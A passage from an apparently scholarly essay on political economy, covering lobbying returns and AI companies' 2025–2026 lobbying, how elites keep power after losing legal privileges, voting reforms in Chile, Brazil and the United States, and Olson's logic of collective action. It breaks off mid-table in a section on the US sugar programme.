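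An average return of 130% doesn't mean that another dollar would earn as much, since early spending may buy access while later spending mostly repeats the same lobbying. The return also measures only the benefit to the company. A provision that earns a company millions may barely affect anyone else, or it may cost the public far more than the company gains.

### When money goes furthest

Lobbying money should have the most effect on issues that few others are following. In 2001, Baumgartner and Leech found that the median issue in their sample of lobbying reports involved only 15 interest groups, while eight issues involved more than 300 each. The half of the issues with the least lobbying accounted for less than 3% of all lobbying. On one of these issues, a company with a few lobbyists may make up most of one side and face nobody on the other. Small groups with a lot at stake also find it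 easier to organise.

The type of opponent matters too. In *Assessing business advantage in Washington lobbying*, Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues used the 98 issues to examine how business's success varies with its opponents. The 2009 book had already reported that business won nine of the eleven issues on which it faced unions. Where business interests alone faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, they won nine of sixteen. The numbers are small, but they suggest that citizen groups have an advantage that union money and members don't provide, probably public sympathy. Leech and colleagues describe how banks, with one of the best-funded lobbies in Washington, repeatedly failed to restrict credit unions. One bank lobbyist complained that people saw credit unions as small "mom-and-pop" businesses. The credit unions also had a federal agency on their side.

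In *Buying Policy?*, Amy McKay (2012) drew on interviews with 776 lobbyists and found little direct relationship between an organisation's financial resources and its success. Money was associated with certain tactics and traits, some of which were associated with success. In separate work on negative lobbying, she found that outcomes depended more on how much lobbying opposed a proposal than on how much supported it. This is consistent with the 98-issue study, in which rich defenders of the status quo had an advantage.

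Lobbying can fail even without opposition, as the telephone companies found. A separate bill needs attention from Congress, and 42 of the 98 issues got too little of it. A company has a better chance with a bill that Congress is going to pass anyway, because it only needs to get a sentence added or removed. Few voters will notice the change, and a study that tracks whole bills may miss it.

European research also finds that opponents and public opinion limit what business can achieve. Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall (2015) studied legislative proposals in the European Union and found business less successful than citizen groups, especially on issues where the two disagreed. Business mostly defended existing policy, while the European Commission and Parliament both wanted to change it. Defending existing policy is therefore an advantage only where change is hard to bring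 about. Anne Rasmussen, Lars Mäder and Stefanie Reher (2018) compared 50 issues in five western European countries and found that public support could help lobbyists get what they wanted, more in some circumstances than in others, so a group can look influential because it asked for something already popular.

### AI companies' lobbying in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Large technology companies, including Meta, had lobbied for such a ban. The Senate removed the ban from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying that year, and Anthropic, which opposed the ban, spent about $3 million. The company with the smaller budget got the outcome it wanted. But state attorneys general from both parties, Republican governors and child-safety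 groups also opposed the ban, so the two sides were much more evenly matched than the two companies.

The ban's supporters tried to add it to the annual defence bill and failed again in December. President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order didn't repeal any state law, but it gave the industry part of what Congress had refused. It is unclear how much of this was due to lobbying, because Trump's own advisers already wanted to override the states.

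Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI systems, did better than Meta with a smaller lobbying budget. In April 2025 the administration required the company to get a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which effectively stopped sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against the restriction in person, and the administration relented in July. In December Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue, and the Commerce Department changed its licensing rules in January 2026.

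Nvidia spent only a few million dollars on federal lobbying in 2025, so by Kang's logic even a small effect on policy could justify the expense. If it spent $5 million and stood to earn $5 billion from permission to sell, the lobbying would have paid for itself if it raised the chance of permission by a tenth of a percentage point. But the budget leaves out Huang's access to the president, which was probably Nvidia's most useful resource.

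Technology companies lobbied against New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and failed to stop it but won changes to its contents. The legislature passed the act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it, and that maximum fell to $1 million. In a tally of bills passed and defeated, this would count as a defeat for the industry, but on the scale that Baumgartner and colleagues used, both sides got some of what they wanted.

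## Why do elites keep power after losing legal privileges?

Reforms that change who has a say in making the law, such as extending the vote, can leave economic life largely unchanged. After the American Civil War, the Southern states had to free about four million enslaved people and, from 1867, to let Black men vote. Yet large landowners continued to dominate Southern farming, and by the early twentieth century most Black men in the South could no longer vote. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain this with a model in which an elite that loses legal power makes up for it with other kinds of power.

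De jure power is power that law or a constitution assigns. De facto power comes from money, force, organisation or knowledge, regardless of the law. In Texas in the early 1870s, a Black tenant farmer had the de jure power to vote against his landlord's candidate, but the landlord had the de facto power to ruin him for it.

### What landowners and workers want

The society in Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, has a small elite of M landowners and a much larger number of citizens, L, who work for them. The two groups disagree about the labour market. If it is competitive, employers bid for workers until each worker earns the full value of what he produces, A, and the landowners make no profit. If it is repressive, laws or threats hold wages down. Repression wastes a fraction δ of output, and the workers get a share λ of the rest. Each landowner's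 gain from repression is then:

ΔR = (1 − λ)(1 − δ)AL / M

Suppose 10 landowners employ 1,000 workers, and each worker can produce £100. In a competitive market, every worker earns £100. If repression wastes 10% of output and workers get 60% of what remains, each worker earns £54, which is £46 less. The landowners share £36,000, or £3,600 each. Each landowner therefore gains about 78 times as much as each worker loses, although the society is £10,000 poorer.

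In the model, only the elite pays for political power, because a landowner has far more to gain from it than a worker does, even though a pound from either might change the odds equally. In the working paper of the same title, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) assumed that the citizens were too numerous to organise such contributions. In the published version, the citizens' failure to contribute follows from the number of people on each side.

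### How the elite decides what to spend

Each period starts in either democracy or nondemocracy. Every landowner chooses an amount θ to spend on de facto power, such as bribes, lobbying or armed gangs. If all M of them spend the same, the elite's power is:

P_E = φMθ

Here φ is the amount of power that a pound buys. The citizens' power is:

P_C = ω + η

The first term, ω, is the strength citizens get from their numbers. It varies unpredictably because nobody knows in advance how well a large crowd will organise. The second term, η, is a fixed advantage that citizens have only in a democracy.

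The landowners have to choose θ before they learn ω. If P_E is at least as large as P_C, the elite chooses a repressive labour market for this period and nondemocracy for the next. Otherwise, the citizens choose a competitive labour market and democracy.

A landowner keeps spending for as long as another pound brings him more than a pound in expected benefit. He stops when:

φ × f × (ΔR + βΔV) = 1

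In this equation, f is how much one more unit of power raises the elite's chance of winning. ΔV is how much better off an elite member expects to be if the next period starts in nondemocracy instead of democracy, and β, a number between 0 and 1, discounts this future benefit. The value of f depends on how strong the elite already is. In a democracy, part of the elite's spending only offsets the citizens' advantage, η, so the relevant strength is φMθ − η.

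Each landowner considers only his own gain, although his spending also helps the other nine. The elite therefore spends less than it would if it acted as one person, and a larger elite has a weaker hold on power.

### Why the vote can leave the odds unchanged

To illustrate the main result with smaller numbers, suppose a pound buys one unit of power and winning is worth £100 to each of the ten landowners, counting both this period's profit and future benefits. A landowner gains from buying another unit only if it raises the elite's chance of winning by more than one percentage point. Suppose also that each extra unit raises that chance by less than the one before, and that the increase falls to one point when the elite has 60 units. In nondemocracy, the landowners then spend £6 each, which we assume gives them a 70% chance of winning.

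Now the country becomes a democracy, and the citizens gain an advantage of 20. If the landowners still spent £60 between them, their strength net of this advantage would be only 40. At that level another unit adds more than one point, so each landowner wants to spend more. They stop at £8 each, when their net strength is 60 again and their chance of winning is 70% again. The increase per landowner is:

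θ(democracy) − θ(nondemocracy) = η / (φM) = 20 / (1 × 10) = 2

Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance. Citizens still win 30% of the time, so labour markets and political regimes keep changing, but democracy does not improve the workers' odds. It only costs the landowners another £2 each. Counting votes would show a large shift of power towards the citizens, and counting political spending would show the elite's resources growing by a third, but neither would show that the odds had stayed the same.

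A bigger democratic advantage can hurt the citizens. If η were 40, every democratic period would cost each landowner an extra £4 instead of £2. He would therefore spend more to avoid democracy, and the elite's chance of winning would rise slightly above 70%.

### What breaks the result

Invariance depends on a pound buying the same amount of power in both regimes. If democracy brings honest courts and police who protect voters, bribes and threats become less effective. When a pound buys only half as much power, a landowner with £100 at stake stops spending once another unit of power adds only two percentage points to the elite's chance of winning, instead of continuing until it adds only one. The elite then accepts a lower chance of winning, and the vote helps the citizens, though by less than their new advantage would suggest. The same happens if each further pound is harder for a landowner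 to spare than the last.

Democracy can also give citizens such a large advantage that the elite gives up. Suppose the citizens' own strength, ω, never falls below −15 and democracy adds 20. An elite that spends nothing then always loses, and spending a little does not change that. Democracy can then become permanent, but this may depend on what the landowners expect of each other, because the older pattern of heavy spending by all of them can survive under the same conditions.

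Third, the result can fail when the elite gains less from repression. In the 2006 version of the model, workers can leave the land for small-scale production, so landowners can't push wages below what this alternative pays. The more productive the alternative, the less landowners gain from controlling politics and the less they spend on it.

Exact invariance is therefore a special case, and few real reforms are likely to meet its conditions. The claim that elites offset part of what they lose is more plausible but harder to test. Nobody observes φ or η directly, so a historian could explain almost any outcome by choosing suitable values afterwards. The model is most useful where an observable event, such as the arrival or departure of an army, changed how easily elites could gain de facto power.

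### Captured democracy

In the basic model, an elite that prevails over the citizens can abolish democracy as easily as it can lower wages. Acemoglu and Robinson also consider a version in which changing the political system takes more power than changing economic institutions. Suppose the citizens' total power is 60 and the elite needs 30 more than that to end elections. An elite with a power of 70 can then write the labour laws but cannot end elections.

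They call this outcome captured democracy. Elections continue, perhaps for decades, while economic institutions favour the elite. Under certain assumptions about how the citizens' strength varies, repression is even more likely in democracy than in nondemocracy, because landowners in a democracy have an additional reason to spend on power. They might be able to end democracy, and the power they buy also helps them keep wages low. The citizens still prefer democracy in this version of the model because it provides public services they value.

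### The South after 1865

Southern planters lost their slaves but kept most of their land. Immediately after the Civil War, all-white electorates chose many former Confederate officers and officials. The Texas legislature elected in 1866 passed vagrancy and apprenticeship laws to control the labour of freed people, who could not vote or testify in court against whites. Congress responded with the Reconstruction Act of 1867, which put the South under military supervision and required the states to let all men vote. About 2,000 Black men held public office in the following years, despite violence by the Ku Klux Klan.

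In Texas, landowners gained legal advantages over their tenants as that supervision weakened. *The Long Shadow of Slavery* (Bellani, Hager and Maurer, 2022) describes how a Republican legislature set up a state police force and a board of education in the early 1870s. The Democrats won the next election and abolished the state police. They also redrew districts to make it harder for Black candidates to win, and barred illiterate people from juries, which helped landowners in lawsuits against their tenants. Neither the army nor the state police guarded the election of 1873, and Black turnout fell across the state. The new legislature gave landlords stronger rights over tenants and their crops. A poll tax followed in 1902, and many Black and poor white Texans stopped voting.

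Other Southern states also passed laws that let landowners claim a tenant's crop ahead of other creditors, punished people without work, and barred employers from hiring away each other's workers. Much of this history fits the model. Federal troops and state police made violence riskier, which lowered φ in the model, and the citizens' legal advantage worked best while those forces were present. From the mid-1870s until the voting restrictions, the region resembled a captured democracy because many Black men still voted but the law increasingly favoured landlords.

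However, the offset was far from complete. Freed people refused to go on working in supervised gangs, and planters had to divide their land among sharecroppers, tenants who gave part of the harvest as rent. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) presents evidence that the labour laws never fully stopped Black workers from moving, so planters had to offer more than they had spent on feeding and housing slaves. By 1870, land prices in the Deep South had fallen by 60%. Lower farm productivity explains part of that fall, but the fall is hard to reconcile with landowners having lost nothing.

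The model also has only two groups, whereas Southern citizens were divided by race. The Democrats repeatedly risked an alliance of poor whites and Black voters against them, most seriously when the Populist Party challenged them in the 1890s. They survived through violence, concessions to white farmers and appeals to racial solidarity. Part of the planters' power therefore came from the votes of other white people, whom the model would count as citizens.

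### Slaveholders' sons

Enslaved people made up about half of all Southern wealth in 1860, and emancipation took that wealth from owners without compensation, except in Washington, D.C. Ager and colleagues used census records to follow roughly 200,000 white household heads from 1860 to 1870 and 350,000 of their sons to 1900. They compared families that were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves.

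Ager and colleagues estimate that, near the top of the wealth distribution, slaveholders had about 38% less wealth in 1870 than families who had been equally rich but owned no slaves. In the published version, they find that the slaveholders' sons had "almost entirely recovered" by 1900 and that the grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. We might have expected about half of the gap to remain in the sons' generation, since roughly half of wealth at the time came from inheritance.

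Ager and colleagues think social connections best explain why slaveholders' sons recovered. The sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families that had lost less than their own, and local histories describe such families helping each other into trade and textile manufacturing. Greater skill at managing farm labour doesn't explain the recovery, since sons who grew up in towns recovered too. The case for connections rests partly on ruling out other explanations, so it is less certain than the recovery itself. If it is right, a count of wealth in 1870 would have badly underestimated these families' prospects, because it left out the connections that helped them rebuild.

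The 1900 census didn't record wealth, so the researchers estimated it from each son's occupation and place of residence. These estimates could miss differences in wealth between two farmers in the same county. The sons caught up only with other white Southerners from rich families, and the whole region had fallen far behind the North. Most importantly, the study measures wealth, which is only one source of de facto power.

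### Slaveholding families in the Texas legislature

Bellani and colleagues searched the 1860 census for everyone who served in the Texas legislature between 1860 and 1900, or for his father or grandfather, and found matches for about three quarters of the legislators. Around 54% came from slaveholding families. Texas had about 29 slaveholders for every 100 families in 1860, so slaveholding families had nearly twice their proportional share of legislators. The families of planters, who owned at least 20 slaves, had about three and a half times theirs.

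The share of legislators from slaveholding families dropped sharply in the legislature elected under military supervision in 1869, then returned to about 60% in 1873. It then declined by only 0.3 percentage points a year and was still around 50% in 1900. The share from planter families, 11.5%, was almost the same in 1900 as in 1861.

These shares alone don't show that slaveholders ran Texas, because legislators in many places come from richer families than their voters, and the count includes a lawyer whose father had owned one slave. But even within the same party, legislators from slaveholding families were more likely to vote for a poll tax and against schooling and voting protections for Black Texans. Their presence therefore probably affected the law, although party discipline and their constituents also influenced their votes.

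Acemoglu and Robinson's model emphasises bribes and force used from outside the government, but in Texas many former slaveholders also had de jure power because they won elections. Counties where Black residents had made more progress during Reconstruction later elected fewer former slaveholders. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that these gains had some lasting effect.

### China and Indonesia

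China's Communist government tried much harder than the United States to remove an old elite. It confiscated landlords' land around 1950, and during the Cultural Revolution it closed universities and persecuted people from "bad" class backgrounds. In *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (2020), Alberto Alesina, Marlon Seror and colleagues combined archival records with modern surveys to compare the grandchildren of the pre-revolutionary elite with their peers. The revolutions largely erased the economic differences in the short run, but the elite's grandchildren now earn about 16% more than their peers and have about 11% more years of schooling.

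To explain the families' higher incomes after they had lost their land and legal privileges, Alesina and colleagues point to skills and attitudes that parents passed on, and to ties between relatives that survived the revolutions. These advantages presumably became more valuable once China restored university entrance exams and opened its markets in the late 1970s. But the old landlords never returned to government, so this is evidence that families can recover economically after losing power, and only weak evidence that they recovered the power.

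Indonesia provides a cleaner test of political persistence. When the dictator Soeharto resigned in May 1998, the mayors who ran the country's districts under his regime were allowed to finish their five-year terms. Those terms had started in different years, so some mayors left within months and others stayed until 2003. *The Non-Democratic Roots of Elite Capture*, by Monica Martinez-Bravo, Priya Mukherjee and Andreas Stegmann (2017), compares districts where these mayors stayed longer with districts where they left early. The two groups should otherwise have been similar, because nobody had set the dates of the terms with Soeharto's fall in mind.

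Districts where the old mayors stayed longer later had worse government, less political competition and more members of the old elite in power. A few more years in office apparently gave the mayors time to build the alliances they would need in elections. All the districts were moving to democracy under the same national laws, so differences in formal voting rights can't explain why the old elite kept more power in some of them. The findings also mean that an elite's ability to offset a reform isn't fixed, because a government can reduce it by replacing officials quickly.

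### Where elites did lose their hold

French armies occupied large parts of western Germany after the Revolution of 1789. They abolished feudal dues, nobles' legal privileges and the guilds that controlled entry to many trades, and introduced a civil code that treated everyone equally. In *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (2011), Daron Acemoglu, Davide Cantoni and colleagues compared these areas with parts of Germany that the French had not reformed, using the growth of towns as a sign of economic growth. Towns grew faster in the occupied areas, especially after 1850.

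The growth of towns is only indirect evidence that the old elites had lost influence. Michael Kopsidis and Daniel Bromley (2016) also dispute the causal claim, arguing that the study's dates for when reforms took effect are wrong and that growth it attributes to the French had other causes. The legal break is easier to establish. Prussia left the French civil code in force when it took over the Rhineland in 1815, and the code remained until 1900.

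In eastern Prussia, the government itself began abolishing serfdom in 1807, but peasants who wanted full ownership of their farms often had to give a third or half of the land to their former lord. The nobles lost a legal privilege but gained larger estates, and they kept police powers over their districts until 1872. In the Rhineland, by contrast, an outside army removed the nobles' privileges and many of their sources of income at the same time, and local landowners had little means of buying the army off.

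Acemoglu and Robinson contrast the American South in 1865 with England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which replaced the king and strengthened Parliament. The English reforms also abolished trading monopolies and other economic privileges, so there was less to gain from recovering political control. Southern planters kept their land and still stood to gain from cheap labour, so they still had a reason to fight for political control.

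An old elite can also lose power without ordinary people gaining much. Acemoglu and Robinson note that after independence in parts of Africa, and after upheavals in Bolivia and Mexico, new rulers adopted some of their predecessors' worst policies. Their model doesn't cover these cases because its elite never changes. A study that traces families, like the one in Texas, would record a sharp break even if wages and working conditions stayed the same.

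## When does the right to vote change policy?

Elites can sometimes offset a new right to vote by spending more on other kinds of power, but some voting reforms have clearly changed elections or government policy. A vote is an unusually equal resource, because a tenant's counts as much as his landlord's. People still get very unequal use from it, because some can't cast it freely and others fill in the ballot wrongly, so it isn't counted. Reforms in Chile and Brazil dealt with these problems without changing who had the right to vote. In the United States, one reform gave women the vote, and another let Black Southerners use a right they already had under the Constitution.

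### How Chilean landowners controlled votes

Literate Chilean men could vote from 1874, but until 1958 each party issued its own ballot papers. A voter had to ask for the paper of the party he wanted, so onlookers could tell how he voted. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson 2006) describes how large landowners took advantage of this. They taught their workers to sign their names, which was enough to get past the literacy requirement, then registered them to vote and went with them to the polls.

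Most of these workers were *inquilinos*, tenants who lived on an estate and worked for its owner. They were free to leave, but life on the estate was usually better than the migrant labour they faced if the owner expelled them. Baland and Robinson use a model to explain why such jobs gave employers political control. An owner who can't watch his workers all day has to make their jobs better than the alternatives, so that fear of dismissal makes them work hard. He can then use the same fear to control how they vote.

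Suppose a tenant's place on the estate is worth 50 pesos more to him than any other work, and voting for the party he prefers is worth 10. If he has to choose, he will give up his vote to keep his place. A self-employed farmer has no job to lose, so a party has to compensate him fully for voting against his own side. A party can therefore buy votes more cheaply in bulk from landowners, with money or favourable policies, than one by one.

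The landowners controlled how their tenants voted. The economist David Ricardo described this kind of control in a work published in 1824, when Britain did not yet have a secret ballot. He wrote of such a tenant, "It is not he who has the vote, really and substantially, but his landlord."

Extending the vote can strengthen an elite that controls how people vote. Some progressive Chileans opposed the 1874 extension because they expected rural workers to vote as their Conservative landlords wished. Bismarck supported wider voting rights in Germany in 1871 because he hoped that landlords' control of the countryside would offset the growing influence of urban workers.

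### What the secret ballot changed

In May 1958 Chile introduced a single official ballot paper that listed every party, and landowners could no longer see how their tenants voted. Baland and Robinson compared elections to Congress before and after the reform in 246 municipalities, which they divided according to the number of tenants relative to registered voters:

| Municipalities | Right-wing vote, 1957 (%) | Right-wing vote, 1965 (%) | Change (percentage points) |
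|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fewer tenants than the median | 32.1 | 15.9 | −16.2 |
| More tenants than the median | 49.1 | 18.8 | −30.3 |

The right lost support everywhere, so the secret ballot can't explain the whole fall. But the right lost 14 points more where tenants were numerous, which shrank the gap between municipalities with many tenants and those with few from 17 points to 3. Municipalities with many other farm workers, who did not live under a landlord in this way, did not lean to the right in 1957, so rural conservatism doesn't explain the original gap.

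In 1961, three years after the reform, the estimated effect was smaller and often not statistically significant. Baland and Robinson expected politics to take time to adjust. But the Christian Democrats, a party founded in 1957, were also growing in these years, and their strong appeal to rural voters may explain some of the later fall. Still, tenants could respond to a new party only if it was safe to vote for it.

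These results measure votes rather than policy. The conservative candidate, Jorge Alessandri, won the first presidential election under the new system by about 33,000 votes out of 1.2 million. In 1967, under a Christian Democratic president, Chile passed a major land reform and legalised farm unions. We would expect both laws if tenants had gained influence, but the laws also had powerful supporters in the cities and the Church.

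Land prices give a better idea of what the landowners had lost. A follow-up study by Baland and Robinson, quoted in Bellemare's *Land and Politics*, found that the secret ballot reduced land prices by about 26% where ties between landlords and tenants were strongest. Buyers had apparently been paying for the tenants' votes as well as the land, though fear of land reform may also have lowered prices. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of elites, the secret ballot lowers φ, the amount of power gained per unit of money spent, so landowners couldn't recover their position simply by spending more.

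### Ballots that didn't count in Brazil

Voting was compulsory for most adults in Brazil, but the paper ballot was an obstacle because voters had to write each candidate's name or number on it. In 1998, São Paulo alone had 1,265 candidates for the state legislature, and almost a quarter of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note. About a quarter of the paper votes for state legislatures were blank or invalid.

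The electoral authority introduced voting machines in the 1990s, mainly to make counting faster and cheaper. A voter typed the candidate's number on a keypad like a telephone's, and the machine displayed the candidate's photograph or a warning that the number was wrong. In 1998 the authority did not have enough machines for the whole country, so with few exceptions only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters received them.

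*Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara 2015) compared municipalities just above this threshold with those just below it. The machines raised the proportion of valid votes from about 78% to about 90% but had no effect on turnout. The increase was about 15 percentage points in places with high illiteracy and 9 points in the others, so the reform changed whose votes counted.

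To find out whether this affected policy, Fujiwara had to compare Brazil's 27 states, because the election was for state governments. Large municipalities used the machines in 1998, and the rest had them by 2002. A state with 80% of its voters in large municipalities therefore switched most of them to the machines in 1998, while a state with 20% switched most of its voters in 2002. If the machines increased health spending, it should have grown faster in the first state after 1998 and faster in the second after 2002.

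In Brazil, a complete switch to electronic voting raised health care's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points over about eight years, an increase of roughly a third. Poorer Brazilians depended on public health care more than richer ones, who often used private doctors. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share of babies born with a low weight fell by about half a percentage point, from an average of 7.7%. Fujiwara found no clear change among better-educated mothers.

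These estimates are less certain than the effect on valid votes because they cover only 27 states. The machines may also have changed policy by preventing some fraud. *Free or fair elections*, a separate study of the same reform, reports that they stopped officials from adding votes during the count, although they made it more attractive to vote more than once. Fujiwara found little evidence that fraud explained the rise in valid votes, but more honest counting could have made some politicians more responsive.

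### Women's votes and child deaths

American women gained the vote at different times in different states, from 1869 until the Nineteenth Amendment extended it nationwide in 1920. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, the economist Grant Miller (2008) used these differences to test whether policy changed soon after each state's reform. According to figures Fujiwara cites, health spending rose by 36% in the first year and by 81% after five years. Much of the money went to door-to-door campaigns that taught families about hygiene, soon after scientists had shown how germs spread disease. Child mortality fell by 8–15%, equivalent to about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide.

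States that gave women the vote early may have been more progressive in other ways, and a gradual change in attitudes could have led to both women's suffrage and higher spending. But a gradual change would not easily explain why spending jumped soon after suffrage in state after state. It is harder to rule out that reformers suddenly won power and then passed both measures.

Politicians seem to have responded to the votes they expected women to cast. *It's Susan B. Anthony Day. Here's how women's suffrage changed the world* notes that women at first turned out at much lower rates than men, yet in 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard–Towner Act, which paid for the health care of mothers and infants. Politicians later reversed some of the early gains (Morgan-Collins 2018), and Congress let the act lapse in 1929. By then politicians had seen that women did not vote as a bloc, which probably made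 them less afraid of losing women's support.

### The end of literacy tests in the American South

The Nineteenth Amendment did little for Black women in the South, where state governments had kept most Black citizens from registering to vote since the end of the nineteenth century. By 1965 the main obstacle was the literacy test, which officials applied more strictly to Black applicants than to white ones. In Mississippi, fewer than 8% of Black adults were registered. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended the tests across most of the South, and within two years more than half of Black adults in every Southern state were registered.

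Seven of the eleven former Confederate states had literacy tests in 1965. Cascio and Washington (2012), in *Valuing the Vote*, used the other four as a comparison group. They examined whether state governments began to give more money to counties with large Black populations, and whether this shift was greater where the Voting Rights Act had removed a test. The comparison accounts for changes that affected the whole South, such as the wider effects of the civil rights movement.

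Over the next decade and a half, state funding per head rose 12.4% more in the average county of a former test state than in a comparison county with the same Black share of the population. Each additional ten percentage points in that share added about 5%. Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) gives higher estimates from a later version of the study, 16.4% and 5.7%.

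Black politicians can't have been the main cause, because the large increase in their numbers came roughly two decades after the Act. White officials apparently directed money towards voters who could now help vote them out. Nearly three quarters of state transfers to Southern localities were for education, but the county figures don't show how much of the extra money reached Black pupils, and counties could have spent some of it on white schools.

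### Why comparisons between countries are less clear

Economists have long expected democracy to increase redistribution. In Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard's 1981 model, the voter with the middle income decides the tax rate. Suppose five people earn 10, 20, 30, 60 and 180, and a 10% tax funds a payment of 6 to each person. If only the richest three can vote, the middle voter earns 60, pays 6 and gets 6 back, so she has no reason to support the tax. If all five can vote, the middle voter earns 30, pays 3 and gets 6 back, so she gains 3.

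The cross-country evidence is much more mixed. Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu and colleagues (2015), in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality*, found that democracy increased tax revenue as a share of national income but had no consistent effect on inequality. In an earlier version, which Fujiwara quotes, they called the existing research "both voluminous and full of contradictory results". Some studies find that democratisation increased public spending, but Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin (2004) argued that democracies and autocracies have similar economic and social policies.

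The average effect is weak partly because democratisation has different effects in different places. If inequality falls in ten new democracies and rises by the same amount in ten others, the average effect is zero, even though democracy affected inequality in all twenty. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found some evidence that inequality tended to rise after democratisation where, for example, land ownership was very unequal or the middle class was not much richer than the poor. The rich may capture the new democracy in some countries, while in others the middle class may use its votes to benefit itself.

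Datasets that classify countries as democracies or autocracies also miss much of what happened in the four reforms. Chile held regular elections before and after 1958, so it could count as a democracy throughout. Another country may start holding elections while landlords or employers still control many votes. Its change of category then exaggerates how much influence poorer people gained.

Whether a study finds an effect also depends on which outcomes it measures. Brazil's voting machines had no detectable effect on total state spending or income inequality, so a study that measured only those outcomes would have found that the machines changed nothing. Income inequality figures don't count visits to a free clinic, however much those visits help poor families. The Voting Rights Act study measured how states divided their money between counties, which national totals would not show.

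The cross-country results could still be right. Cause and effect are harder to separate in those studies than at Brazil's 40,500-voter threshold, because countries often become democratic during economic crises, but the studies cover far more places. The four reforms show that voting reforms can have large effects, but they may not be typical, since researchers have less reason to study a reform that appears to have changed nothing.

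### Would a count of eligible voters have noticed?

In all four cases, the reform gave effective votes to a large group whose needs differed from those of people whose votes already counted. Politicians already had to win elections, and in the Brazilian and American cases they could quickly supply something the group wanted, such as a clinic or a school grant. Opponents also had no easy way to undo the change. Chilean landowners couldn't see the new ballots, and most American states had secret ballots by the time women could vote, so husbands couldn't check their wives' votes. In much of the South, the Voting Rights Act required federal approval for any change to election rules, which made it harder to replace literacy tests with another obstacle.

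A count of eligible voters would have clearly shown only women's suffrage, which roughly doubled the electorate. It would not have shown the later reversals, because women still had the vote when Congress let the Sheppard–Towner Act lapse. The number of adult citizens hardly changed in 1965, although the number of registered voters rose sharply, so the count would have shown the effect of the Voting Rights Act only if it had treated people kept out by literacy tests as ineligible.

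Brazil's reform was visible in the number of valid votes, but not in eligibility or turnout. Chile's reform was visible only in the weaker link between the number of tenants in a municipality and its support for right-wing parties. The number of valid votes would not have revealed it, because tenants were already casting valid votes before the reform.

Lord Stanley, a British politician, described a more useful count in 1841. He said people forecast county elections in England by counting the great landowners and considering how many tenants each had. This method assigned each vote to the person who controlled it. In Chile, it would have worked fairly well in 1957 but failed by 1965.

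## Why do large groups lose to small ones?

People who fully control their own votes and money may still get little from them if they don't act together with others who want the same thing. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups usually fail to act together, so small groups can beat them even when the small groups have less at stake in total. The American sugar programme, which costs consumers more than it earns producers, fits his argument well. But his critics have shown that a group's size often matters less than how much each member has at stake, and some very large groups have won.

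### Olson's argument

Many social scientists had assumed that groups pursue their common interests much as individuals pursue their own. Olson argued that groups won't necessarily do so, even if every member is rational and agrees on the goal. When a group wins a tariff or a new law, all its members benefit, including those who did nothing to help. Each member therefore gives up all the time or money he contributes but gets only a fraction of the benefit it produces. This gives him a reason to free ride, which gets stronger as his fraction shrinks.

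Olson's condition for a group to act without outside help is that at least one member satisfies:

F > C / V

V is the benefit's value to the whole group, C is the cost of obtaining it, and F is the member's fraction of the benefit. A member who satisfies the condition would gain even if he paid the entire cost.

Suppose five equal firms would share $10 million from a new tariff, and a campaign for it costs $1 million. C / V is 10% and each firm's fraction is 20%, so a firm that paid for the whole campaign would get $2 million back. Ten million consumers would save a total of $20 million if the tariff failed. If a campaign against it also costs $1 million, C / V is only 5%, but each consumer's fraction is 0.00001%, or $2. A consumer who gave $1 would have to raise the chance of winning by 50 percentage points to break even. The consumers could raise $2 million by giving 20 cents each, but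 each does better by keeping her 20 cents, so the group with twice as much at stake may do nothing.

Olson argued that a member of a large organisation need not fear that others will follow his example if he doesn't contribute, because nobody notices one missing subscription. He contrasts this with small groups by quoting the philosopher David Hume, who observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows the project will collapse if he doesn't do his part. A thousand neighbours could hardly manage it, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

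Taxation is Olson's best evidence that goodwill doesn't solve the problem. States can draw on patriotism and provide law and order, which almost everyone wants, yet no major state in modern history has financed itself through voluntary contributions. This shows that voluntary giving is too small to run a state, but it may still be enough to run a campaign, which costs far less.

### When the largest member pays for everyone

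Olson also described a reverse effect, which he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Suppose three shipping companies get 60%, 30% and 10% of the benefit from deepening a harbour, and each metre costs $3 million. The first metre is worth $9 million to the three together, the second $6 million and the third $4 million. The largest company's share of these benefits is $5.4 million, $3.6 million and $2.4 million, so it would pay for the first two metres by itself. The second company's share of the first metre is only $2.7 million, so neither smaller company would pay for any deepening.

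The largest company therefore pays the full $6 million and gets $9 million of benefit, while the other two get $6 million of benefit for free. It could threaten to stop paying unless they contributed, but the threat isn't very credible, because carrying it out would leave the company $3 million worse off. Nobody pays for the third metre, although it is worth $1 million more than it costs. Olson thought this kind of reasoning could help explain why large countries bear a disproportionate share of the cost of alliances such as NATO.

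The effect matters for resource counts because it means that inequality within a group helps the group. If ten companies each got 10% of the benefit, none would pay for even the first metre, though their combined resources might be just as large.

### The American sugar programme

The United States keeps sugar expensive by restricting imports and limiting how much domestic processors may sell. It also lends processors money against their sugar, which they can hand over instead of repaying the loan if prices fall too far. In 2022 refined sugar cost more than twice as much in the United States as on the world market, according to GAO's *Sugar Program* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. Its estimates of the annual effects are:

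| | Producers | End consumers |
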